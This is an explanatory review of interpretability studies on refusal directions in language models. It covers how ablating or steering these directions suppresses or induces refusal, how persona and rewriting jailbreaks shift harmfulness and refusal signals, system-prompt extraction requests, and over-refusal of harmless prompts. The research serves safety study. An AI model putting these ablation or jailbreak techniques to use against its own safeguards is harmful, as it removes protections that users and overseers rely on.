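Another of their tests gives better evidence that the directions in a cone differ. For each prompt, they checked whether any of several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal, and compared this with sampling the same number of responses using a single direction. With few samples, using several directions succeeded on more prompts, which suggests that different directions work on different prompts. With many samples, chance variation in the responses mattered more than the choice of direction.

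### Directions at right angles can still interact

If r and v are at right angles, ablating v leaves x·r unchanged at that point in the network, but it can change x·r in later layers, which compute new values from what remains. Suppose the next layer of the invented model adds half of the first coordinate to the second. Harmful prompts then move from (3, 3) to (3, 4.5), but if we ablate the first coordinate beforehand, the second stays at 3.

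Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Using 128 harmful prompts, they then ablated one direction and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer considered. Optimising under this condition, they found several refusal directions that were close to independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Later directions were less effective than earlier ones, but still much more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together suppressed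 refusal more than ablating one, and ablating four or more suppressed it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this gain.

The evidence supports several separable contributions to refusal, but these need not be separate routes from a prompt to a refusal, as the researchers conclude when they say that several independent mechanisms drive it. For example, if a model refused based on the sum of N coordinates, ablating one would leave the values of the others unchanged, and ablating more would lower the sum further. The cosines would shift a little because ablation shortens the activation, but this hardly matters in thousands of dimensions. The optimisation also imposed independence only on the first 90% of layers, so the contributions could interact in the rest.

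The number of independent directions is still an open question. Each new direction had to be independent of all the earlier ones, starting with the difference-in-means direction, so a different starting point could produce a different list. The researchers also report high variance between runs. They optimised every direction toward the same target responses, generated with the difference-in-means direction, and acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

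### Different vectors, similar circuits

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides more direct evidence that different refusal vectors act through shared mechanisms. The researchers compared a difference-in-means vector with two vectors trained by other methods, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they estimated which connections between the model's components carried its effect on refusal.

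For the difference-in-means vector, about a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. A larger set of connections for one vector contained about 90% or more of a smaller set for another. The connections found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%.

This overlap is good evidence that the vectors share a mechanism after the layer where the researchers add them. It is less clear that the mechanism is specific to refusal, because the researchers did not steer any other behaviour. If steering for politeness used most of the same connections, the overlap would partly reflect how the model turns any steering vector into text.

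Cheng and colleagues also set 85 to 96% of each vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model, and kept those with the most influence on the output. The resulting vectors retained most of the original effect, so they are further examples of different vectors that have similar effects. The three methods agreed on the important coordinates more often than chance would predict, which the researchers interpret as a shared low-dimensional subspace. That description depends on the choice of coordinates for the residual stream.

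When the researchers froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head takes from each token, at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. With the patterns fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its normalised input, so the contributions of different vectors roughly add up. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes a similar approximation for the model's final readout, in tasks where steering changes the probability of a particular word. If the approximation holds, two vectors at a wide angle have the same effect whenever the readout turns them into the same change. But the feedforward layers are not linear, and removing the steering vector from their inputs reduced its effect by about 45%, so the shared mechanism can only approximately resemble a sum.

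### Directions that safety training changes

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for safety directions in how training changes a model's activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and compared its activations before and after. At each layer, they fitted a linear map Wx + b that predicts the new activation from the old activation x. If training shifted every activation by the same amount, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes how the change depends on x. A singular value decomposition of W − I gives directions at right angles to each other, ordered by the size of the change along them.

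The effective rank here is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the total squared size. With ordinary supervised training, the effective rank was one throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, it was still rising at the last layer. The number of directions therefore depends on the layer, the training method and the chosen share.

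The largest direction predicted refusal well in later layers, and ablating it at layer 25 left the trained model unable to refuse. Smaller directions at layer 14 responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to fictional or hypothetical framing, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts. A third responded to instructions to begin with an agreeable phrase in an imagined scenario. Ablating this third direction stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks, but it still refused other kinds.

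Pan and colleagues also estimated how much each layer-14 direction contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25. One direction scored 0.517, much more than the others. Two scored 0.094 and 0.086, and the direction for fictional framing scored −0.108, meaning it made refusal less likely.

The axes need the same caution as principal components, especially where singular values are nearly equal. The selective ablation is therefore stronger evidence for a direction's label than its place in the list. The method also describes only what the extra training changed, so, as Pan and colleagues note, it can miss features the model already had.

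Pan and colleagues infer that the usual refusal direction is an aggregate of several safety directions, because each of the first 100 directions at a layer had a cosine near zero with it, although the best of them predicted refusal almost as accurately. This claim is harder to assess because it depends on how close to zero the cosines were. If the directions are orthogonal, their squared cosines with the usual direction add up to the share of its squared length that lies in their span. A hundred cosines of 0.1 would account for all of it, while a hundred of 0.016, about the level expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions, would account for less than 3%.

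### Counting dimensions until control stops improving

Even if one direction controls refusal, two might control it better. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) say a behaviour has steering dimensionality t if control over it improves as the subspace grows to t dimensions and then levels off. They test control with both steering and ablation, and count a response as a success only if it is coherent.

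One study tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers computed the activation differences for 200 contrasting pairs and built the subspaces from the cluster averages, singular vectors or principal components of those differences. With a single cluster, the cluster average is the difference in means. In both models, one dimension gave nearly full control over refusals of harmful requests, and further dimensions added little.

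These results are consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a refusal direction exists, but they don't show that it is unique. Singular vectors controlled refusal in both Qwen and Llama, as expected, since the first one often lies close to the average difference within the pairs. Principal component analysis subtracts that average first, so its leading component describes how the differences vary from pair to pair. That component controlled refusal reliably in Qwen but not in Llama. The Qwen result is better evidence than the singular vector result that a quite different direction can also control refusal.

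Wang and colleagues got different results for instructed refusal, in which the prompt tells the model to decline every request. They built the instructed-refusal subspaces from pairs of written responses, one refusing and one complying with the same harmless request. Ablating even a five-dimensional subspace was ineffective in Llama. In Qwen, it affected refusal but also made the responses less coherent. Ablating the subspace for safety refusals did little to stop instructed refusals in either model.

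These results make it likely that the two kinds of refusal depend on partly different activations. They are weaker evidence that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions, because the subspace tested may have been the wrong one and another with five dimensions might work. The researchers also recorded activations for safety refusals at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, but recorded those for instructed refusals at the end of a finished response. The later recordings may capture the features of a completed refusal instead of whatever makes the model begin one. Comparing prompts with and without the instruction to refuse would be a fairer test.

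### Over-refusal and refusal style

Models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as to translate an alarming sentence. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) argues that this over-refusal varies with the task and occupies more dimensions than refusal of harmful requests. The researchers computed separate directions for different tasks and asked how much of each set a single direction could capture.

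| Model | Harmful-refusal directions | Over-refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The gap is large only in Llama, and some of Llama's over-refusal directions come from fewer than 20 refusals. Small samples add noise that pushes estimated directions apart, especially when refusal shifts the activations much less than a change of task does. Part of the apparent extra dimensionality could therefore be sampling error.

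Ablating the direction for refusals of harmful requests in Llama reduced those refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Maskey and colleagues emphasise that it removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. The difference is smaller relative to the starting rates, with correct refusals falling by 69% and over-refusals by 55%. The direction clearly affects both kinds, so the experiment is better evidence that a single direction cannot correct over-refusal selectively than that over-refusal is controlled separately.

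A direction can also change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with requests that Gemma 2 9B reveal its hidden instructions. The model refused both, but it tended to mention danger when refusing harmful requests and being a language model when refusing to reveal its instructions. The directions that separated each kind of request from ordinary questions were about 75 degrees apart.

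When the researchers added the harmfulness direction while the model responded to requests about itself, the model still refused more than 80% of the time. Matches to a list of safety terms, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random vectors of the same size. The test used only ten prompts, and the list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals. A smaller increase in Gemma 2 2B supports the basic result.

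Khindkar and Povarova also report that the reverse intervention was about ten times weaker. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the frequency of wording about being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 matches per 100 tokens. The absolute increase was about a third of that from the original intervention, but the relative increase was larger, at 13-fold rather than fourfold. The two word lists also differ in length and content, so the experiment can't establish how much stronger one direction is than the other.

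Their ablation results are better evidence about what controls refusal. Switching off 250 SAE features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of self-reference requests at 100%. Switching off the features for self-reference reduced refusals of self-reference requests to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

### Whether the results conflict

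Most of these findings could be true of the same model. Suppose the invented model keeps its rule but represents dangerous requests at (6, 0) and requests about its own instructions at (0, 6). One number still decides whether it refuses. Adding enough of either coordinate to a harmless prompt causes a refusal, so the two axes are interchangeable for steering. Ablating the first coordinate stops the model from refusing dangerous requests but not requests about its instructions. If the wording of a refusal depends on which coordinate is larger, the two axes also control the style of refusal.

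This would explain why Joad and colleagues found their directions almost interchangeable for steering but not for ablation, and why one dimension was enough for safety refusals in Wang and colleagues' experiments but did not transfer to instructed refusals. A difference in means computed only from dangerous requests lies along the first axis, so ablating it gives full control over that kind of refusal but leaves the second coordinate unchanged. The diagonal would control both kinds, but a researcher who sampled only dangerous requests would have no reason to look for it.

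The idea that refusal depends on a single sum of several inputs fits so many possible results that its agreement with these supports it only modestly. Two separate readouts, one for safety and one for instructions, would also explain why control did not transfer. Researchers could test between these explanations by calculating how the probability of refusal responds to small changes in the activations at one layer, for many prompts of each kind. The direction of greatest increase would be nearly the same for every kind of refusal if there is a single sum, but would be similar within each kind and different between them if there are separate readouts.

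## Whether harmfulness and refusal are two things or one

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two sets differ in what the user asks for and in what the model is about to do, so the resulting vector may mix harmfulness with refusal.

In the earlier example, harmfulness adds a vector h, refusal adds a vector r, and the model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. The difference in means is r + 0.8h for refusal and h + 0.8r for harmfulness. If h and r are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between these two differences is 1.6/1.64, or 0.98. Two unrelated quantities can therefore give almost the same direction when one nearly always accompanies the other. To separate them, a researcher needs harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

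### Two token positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied these exceptions in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. The model has read the full request at both positions.

At each position, Zhao and colleagues located the cluster of harmful prompts the model refused and the cluster of harmless prompts it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the exceptions, meaning the harmful prompts it answered and the harmless prompts it refused. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to the harmful ones it refused. After the formatting tokens, the exceptions grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao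 and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

The clustering shows which difference is larger at each position, but the smaller one may still be present. Suppose harmfulness moves the activation by 3 along one axis and refusal moves it by 1 along another, and the sizes are reversed at the later position. The exceptions would switch clusters even though both positions use the same two axes. The differences between the main clusters would be (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.6. With the same axes, a cosine of 0.1 would require one effect to be about 20 times as large as the other at each position. So either each position contains almost purely one quantity, or the directions change between positions.

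The pattern may not hold for all prompts. Maskey and colleagues found that harmless prompts their model refused overlapped with the clusters of prompts it answered. This result is closer to what Zhao and colleagues saw at the end of the instruction.

### Asking the model about harm

Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not use refusal rates to distinguish the two. They instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

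The result for the harmfulness direction is good evidence that it does more than promote refusal, because "Certainly" is not how a model begins a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that suggests refusal. With harmful requests, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". It is more likely that the direction promotes the word "No" regardless of how the model classifies the request than that it makes harmful requests seem harmless. If so, the answer would not show whether the classification had changed. Asking for the letters A or B, with their meanings swapped in half of the trials, would avoid this problem.

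A reader of the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function, and that the direction may just elicit refusal words. They expected mixed results if the question did not specify the possible answers.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a comparison with a random vector of the same size, the harm direction reversed no replies in Llama, so the causal evidence is better for Qwen.

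Zhao and colleagues also used the clusters at the end of the instruction to detect harmful prompts. On prompts that use persuasion to get around Qwen2's safety training, they report 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Both results suggest that information about harm can remain in the activations when a model fails to refuse.

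### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether two measures capture different traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. A classmate's rating of a child's honesty, for example, depends on the child's honesty and on how the classmate rates people in general. To separate these influences, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares the correlations.

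Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar for every method.

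Meeting the first requirement is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity. The fourth requirement is of little use with only two traits, because each pair of methods gives just one correlation between the two traits.

Tests often fail the third requirement. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings may mostly have reflected whether classmates liked a child, but anyone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

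Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original method includes no significance tests and ignores measurement error, which lowers correlations. Measurement error from the choice of prompts is minor for many directions in language models. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the refusal direction in the open model OLMo-3 from separate halves of the prompts and found a reliability of 0.99. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has already adapted the method to 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether those meant to measure the same concept rank models similarly.

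### The matrix for harmfulness and refusal

For directions, cosines can replace correlations. The traits are harmfulness and refusal, and the method can be the token position, the prompt set or the estimator. The cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2 is between different traits at different positions, so it could be low because the traits differ, because the positions differ, or both. Campbell and Fiske warned about this design, which measures each trait by a different method.

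*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Zhao and colleagues' two directions as differences between the same sets of harmful and harmless prompts, read at different tokens. The low cosine between the directions is evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct if the token position determines which trait a direction measures. But if the contrast between the prompt sets determines the trait, the low cosine means that two measures of the same trait disagree.

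Campbell and Fiske found a similar case in data from a 1936 study of social intelligence. They first treated social intelligence and mental alertness as the traits, and tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the methods. The correlations did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. When they instead treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, the same correlations gave some support to comprehension and vocabulary. Marsh and colleagues recommend treating traits and methods symmetrically for this reason.

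| Comparison | Expected if the traits are distinct | Published cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness at different positions | High | Aligned between prompt and response in late layers (Chua and colleagues) |
| Refusal at different positions | High | Aligned between prompt and response in late layers (Chua and colleagues) |
| Harmfulness and refusal at the same position | Lower | 0.977 at the end of the instruction in GPT-OSS (Reblitz-Richardson); near zero in responses in late layers (Chua and colleagues) |
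| Harmfulness and refusal at different positions | Lower | About 0.1 in Llama 2 (Zhao and colleagues); 0.16 in GPT-OSS (Reblitz-Richardson) |
| Refusal with different prompt sets | High | 0.70 on average (Joad and colleagues) |
| Refusal with different estimators | High | 0.10 to 0.42 (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Harmfulness with different prompt sets or estimators | High | None in these studies |

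The two cosines for GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, follow a pattern like that of the schoolchildren's ratings. The averages for harmful and harmless prompts are about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. The cosine between this direction and a refusal direction read at a later position is 0.16. When both directions are read at the same position, the cosine is 0.977 after rescaling each coordinate to the same variance. By Campbell and Fiske's third requirement, two measures of harmfulness would have to agree even more closely than this. But Reblitz-Richardson notes that the contrasts for the two directions overlap at this position, and two unrelated quantities gave 0.98 in the example above. In the model's written reasoning, where the directions are less entangled, the cosine falls to 0.49.

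The missing comparisons require better contrasts, in which only one trait changes. At each of the two positions, a researcher could measure refusal by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts it answered, and measure harmfulness by comparing refused harmful prompts with refused harmless ones. This would give four directions and six cosines between pairs of them.

Joad and colleagues derived a direction for refusing benign prompts from a similar contrast. Its cosine with the standard refusal direction was about 0.10, so only about 1% (0.10²) of the standard direction's squared length lies along it. Either the standard direction consists mostly of harmfulness, or models refuse harmful and benign prompts in different ways.

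### Harmfulness and refusal in the response

Chua and colleagues come closest to a complete matrix, because they also measured both traits in the first 32 tokens of the response. Their harmfulness direction in the response is the average for harmful responses minus the average for benign ones. Their refusal direction is the average for refusals of harmful prompts minus the average for harmful responses to the same kind of prompt. Because the prompts are harmful in both cases, this comparison avoids the main confound.

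At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, all four directions were entangled. At layer 27, directions for the same trait were aligned between prompt and response, and directions for different traits were nearly perpendicular. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske require, and Chua and colleagues report it in five model families. But they chose layers using a score that multiplies the agreement within each trait by the separation between traits, so finding the pattern at the best-scoring layer is weaker evidence than finding it at a layer chosen in advance.

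The cosine between the two response directions is also hard to interpret, because the average for harmful responses enters one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. If a, b and c are the averages for harmful responses, benign responses and refusals, the directions are a − b and c − a. If the three averages were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the directions would be −0.5. A value near zero could therefore mean that the two directions share a component that offsets this effect.

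Successful jailbreaks provide evidence that doesn't depend on cosines between directions. At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks that assign the model a persona had high values on the harmfulness direction and low values on the refusal direction. Jailbreaks that rewrite the request had low values on the harmfulness direction and high values on the refusal direction. A single quantity could not produce both patterns, so this is good evidence for at least two dimensions. It is weaker evidence that "refusal" is the right label for the second direction, since the model complied with the rewritten requests despite their high values on it.

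HARC is also a training method meant to couple the two directions. It penalises the model when harmful prompts and responses have a low cosine with either direction, or when harmless prompts have a positive one. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9% and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 11% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced jailbreak success to 16% but raised refusals of the harmless prompts to 24%.

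The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose in the layers that HARC trained, so the angle between them is not a fixed property of the two concepts. The results do not show that recognising harm now causes refusal, because the coupling penalty treats the two directions separately and can reach zero without any causal link between them. HARC also penalises changes to the model's responses to harmless prompts, which could explain some of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

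### How refusal depends on harmfulness

Two quantities can be distinct even if one causes the other. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite judgements. The experiment copied part of the activation from one request to the other and measured how much of the full effect on refusal and on moral judgement carried over. Copying 16 dimensions associated with moral content transferred 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of that on refusal. Copying a single harm direction transferred 33% of the effect on refusal.

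This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm but on little else in the model's moral representations. The evidence is limited because the confidence interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test.

The results differed in the other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral content transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while copying the harm direction alone transferred 59% of the effect on refusal. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions made almost no difference. Ablating OLMo-3's refusal direction barely changed its accuracy. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were unclear, and Reblitz-Richardson had only correlational evidence for GPT-OSS. Refusal may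 therefore be more separate from other moral judgements in some models than in others.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* gives another case of nearly perpendicular directions that interact. Steering Llama toward a compliant persona reduced its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the steered responses were incoherent. Ablating the persona direction at the layer where the researchers had added it restored refusal to 96.8%, but this largely undid the intervention. Ablating it two layers later restored refusal to 85.9%, which is better evidence that persona affects refusal after the model has computed it.

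### Harmful requests in other languages

A model can also fail to refuse harmful prompts that it still distinguishes from harmless ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of online text, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A direction computed from the first group of languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the second. In most languages, a random harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher on this direction than a random harmless one.

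*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that such scores can depend on superficial features of the test prompts. But in Gemma 2 9B, the best classifiers that Aziz and colleagues built from these directions were over 90% accurate on two other multilingual datasets, so the finding that information about harm survives is fairly secure for that model.

Harmfulness and refusal may still be a single direction. Aziz and colleagues used one direction for both. They called a prompt's value along it the harmfulness score, and ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal. A single quantity with a fixed threshold could explain most of their results. Suppose harmless English prompts score 0 and harmful ones score 6, and the model refuses prompts that score above 4. If every score is 3 lower in Swahili, the scores still separate the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses neither. Aziz and colleagues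 found that harmful prompts scored lower in these languages, and that adding more of the same direction often restored refusal. Even then, the model didn't refuse some prompts, so lower scores may not be the whole explanation.

Harmfulness and refusal can also be compared without using directions, by looking at the labels given by models trained to check other models' outputs. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests whether adding refusal phrases to responses changes these models' labels for harmfulness and refusal. The two labels tended to change together, but the harmfulness label often changed alone. This supports treating the labels as distinct, although it does not show how the models represent them.

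### Which axes to use within the plane

If harmfulness and refusal have separate effects on the activations, those effects define a plane but do not determine which directions a researcher should use to describe it. The table shows the direction each contrast would give if harmfulness always added a vector h, refusal always added a vector r, and the two vectors were equally long and perpendicular.

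| Contrast | Direction | Cosine with h | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful minus all harmless, with 90% and 10% refused | h + 0.8r | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | h + r | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Refused harmful minus refused harmless | h | 1 | 0 |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | r | 0 | 1 |
| Answered harmful minus refused harmless | h − r | 0.71 | −0.71 |

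The vectors h + r and h − r are also at right angles and span the same plane as h and r. The first measures whether a prompt is both harmful and refused. The second measures whether the model made a mistake, with one sign for complying with a harmful prompt and the opposite sign for refusing a harmless one. A developer looking for mistakes might prefer these axes. Researchers choose h and r because each comes from a contrast that keeps the other label fixed. That is a good reason if they want to study those labels, but the labels come from the people who assembled the prompts, and the model may divide requests differently.

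The averages for the four groups lie in one plane only if refusal adds the same vector to harmful prompts as to harmless ones, or if the two vectors differ only within that plane. Researchers can test whether the vectors are the same by computing the difference between the averages for refused and answered prompts, separately for harmful and harmless requests. If the two differences had a low cosine similarity at the same layer and token position, and each was stable across new sets of prompts, "refusal" would refer to more than one direction.

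## Reasons other than sparsity for preferring one basis

Hans Eysenck described personality with two main axes, extraversion and neuroticism. His student Jeffrey Gray rotated these axes within the same plane and called the new ones impulsivity and anxiety. Both pairs fit questionnaire answers equally well, so psychologists looked for other evidence, including the effects of drugs and how people learn from reward and punishment. Interpretability researchers can look for similar evidence about refusal directions.

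### Eysenck's axes and Gray's

In Gray's theory, extraversion is the balance between impulsivity and anxiety, and neuroticism is their sum. *Personality and Conditioning* (Zinbarg and Revelle, 1989) describes this as a 45-degree rotation, like the one that turned verbal and spatial ability into a general factor and a contrast between the two. *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality* (Pickering and Corr, 2008) puts the angle at about 30 degrees. An article in The Psychologist describes Gray's anxiety as roughly two parts neuroticism to one part introversion, which places it about 27 degrees from the neuroticism axis.

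Both men had biological reasons for their axes. Eysenck thought that introverts have higher arousal in the cortex and so learn associations more easily, unless the situation overstimulates them. Gray thought that people differ in two brain systems, one sensitive to signals of punishment and the other to signals of reward. The theories differ most clearly on reward. Eysenck expected introverts to learn better than extraverts from reward, as they do from punishment, while Gray expected extraverts to learn better from it.

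Gray's best evidence was that anti-anxiety drugs changed how animals responded to signals of punishment and to missing rewards, but had little effect on their reactions to reward. Newer drugs that act on the brain differently changed the same behaviours. This suggests that there is a real system behind them, and that the argument is not circular, as it would be if anxiety just meant whatever the drugs reduce. The evidence for the reward axis was much weaker. Gray drew it at right angles to anxiety and named it after a label that lay near the line. Pickering and Corr note that "optimistic" would have fitted as well as "impulsive", and that Gray admitted the choice was ad hoc.

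Zinbarg and Revelle compared the theories in four experiments, in which people learned when to respond to a cue and when to hold back. Performance depended on impulsivity and anxiety more consistently than on extraversion and neuroticism. In two experiments, the interaction between impulsivity and anxiety explained differences that extraversion and neuroticism did not.

That result would be impossible if the four traits lay exactly in one plane and had only linear effects, because each pair would then contain the same information. But an interaction can distinguish the pairs even if the traits lie in one plane. Under Gray's definitions, impulsivity times anxiety is proportional to N² − E², where N is neuroticism and E is extraversion, and an analysis that includes only the product E × N omits these squared terms. So predictions can favour one pair of axes, but only if the researcher has a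 reason to expect a simple interaction on the true axes.

The experiments also counted against Gray. High anxiety hindered learning in impulsive people, even for cues that signalled punishment, which Gray expected anxiety to help people learn. The questionnaire scores didn't fit a 45-degree rotation either. Under that rotation, anxiety should correlate at about 0.71 with neuroticism and −0.71 with extraversion, but the correlations were 0.73 to 0.88 with neuroticism and −0.16 to −0.51 with extraversion. Zinbarg and Revelle concluded that impulsivity lies outside the plane, because the extraversion questionnaire mainly measures sociability.

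In 2000, Gray and Neil McNaughton separated fear from anxiety, partly because the drugs that affected rats' reactions to a cat that was present differed from those that affected their reactions to a cat that might be present. In Corr and McNaughton's account, conflict between approach and avoidance activates a third system, so two axes are no longer enough. By 2008, Pickering and Corr thought the evidence favoured extraversion as the trait linked to the reward system, which brought back one of Eysenck's axes. They also describe simulations in which three brain systems varied independently, but the average output of the reward system depended on all three. A questionnaire that measured this output would therefore mix the effects of all three systems.

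The biological evidence was useful because it could contradict a proposed angle, but it did not determine which angle was correct. It may also have applied to only some behaviour, since *Testing problems in J.A. Gray's personality theory* (Corr, 2001) quotes a comparative review that described both theories as relevant to only a restricted range.

Mood researchers have had a similar dispute. James Russell described moods by how pleasant and how activated they are, while David Watson and Auke Tellegen preferred axes of positive and negative affect, rotated about 45 degrees from Russell's. Excitement, which is both pleasant and activated in Russell's terms, is just high positive affect in theirs. Gray's theory links positive affect to the reward system, but this is a reason to prefer Watson and Tellegen's axes only if one already accepts the theory.

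### Replication in new samples

Psychologists have more confidence in a factor that reappears in a new sample. They often compare the two versions with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

r꜀ = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / √(Σⱼ xⱼ² × Σⱼ yⱼ²)

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the loadings of test j in the two samples. The coefficient is the cosine similarity between the two columns of loadings. By the usual cut-offs, a value of 0.85 to 0.94 means the factors are fairly similar, and 0.95 or more means researchers can treat them as equal. The cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.95 correspond to angles of about 32 and 18 degrees.

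The coefficient can be misleading when all the loadings are positive. Suppose a factor has loadings of 0.7 on two verbal tests and 0.5 on two spatial tests in one sample, and the reverse in another. The coefficient is 1.40/1.48 = 0.946, almost high enough to call the factors equal despite the reversal.

Replication helps to exclude axes that depend on chance features of a sample. It relies on the same factors being present in both samples, and it gives no reason to prefer one rule for choosing axes over another if both give stable axes.

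Measurement invariance is stricter. It requires the loadings to be the same in different groups, so that a given change in a factor has the same effect on test scores in each. Stronger versions also require equal intercepts, which are the scores expected from people at zero on every factor. In *Bridging Classical and Revised Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory Research*, Espinoza Oyarce, Burns and colleagues (2021) reorganised a questionnaire based on Gray's theory to cover the three systems of its revised version. The new scales were invariant across age, sex and time.

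This supports comparing groups on these scales, but it doesn't support Gray's axes over Eysenck's. If the loadings Λ fit every group, the loadings ΛT fit equally well, where T is any invertible matrix that is the same for all groups. The theory could rule out some of these alternatives by requiring the systems to be uncorrelated, but *The Behavioral Inhibition System/Behavioral Activation System Scales* describes the evidence that they are uncorrelated as limited.

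Refusal directions have replicated inconsistently. Joad and colleagues' directions would count as equal when the new prompts came from the same category, but the average cosine between datasets was 0.70, well below the threshold for fair similarity.

No one seems to have formally tested refusal for measurement invariance. Aziz and colleagues' multilingual results show why such a test would be useful. Harmful prompts scored lower in languages with little online text, which could mean that the model detects less harm in them or that the intercept changes with the language. In the second case, the same score would indicate different amounts of harm in English and Swahili.

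### Loadings specified in advance

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers must specify part of the loading table before they look at the data, usually by setting some loadings to zero, so they can't choose a rotation afterwards. With m factors, the first m − 1 suitably placed zeros for each factor only fix the rotation and can't worsen the fit. Any further zeros are predictions that the data can contradict, provided there are enough measured variables.

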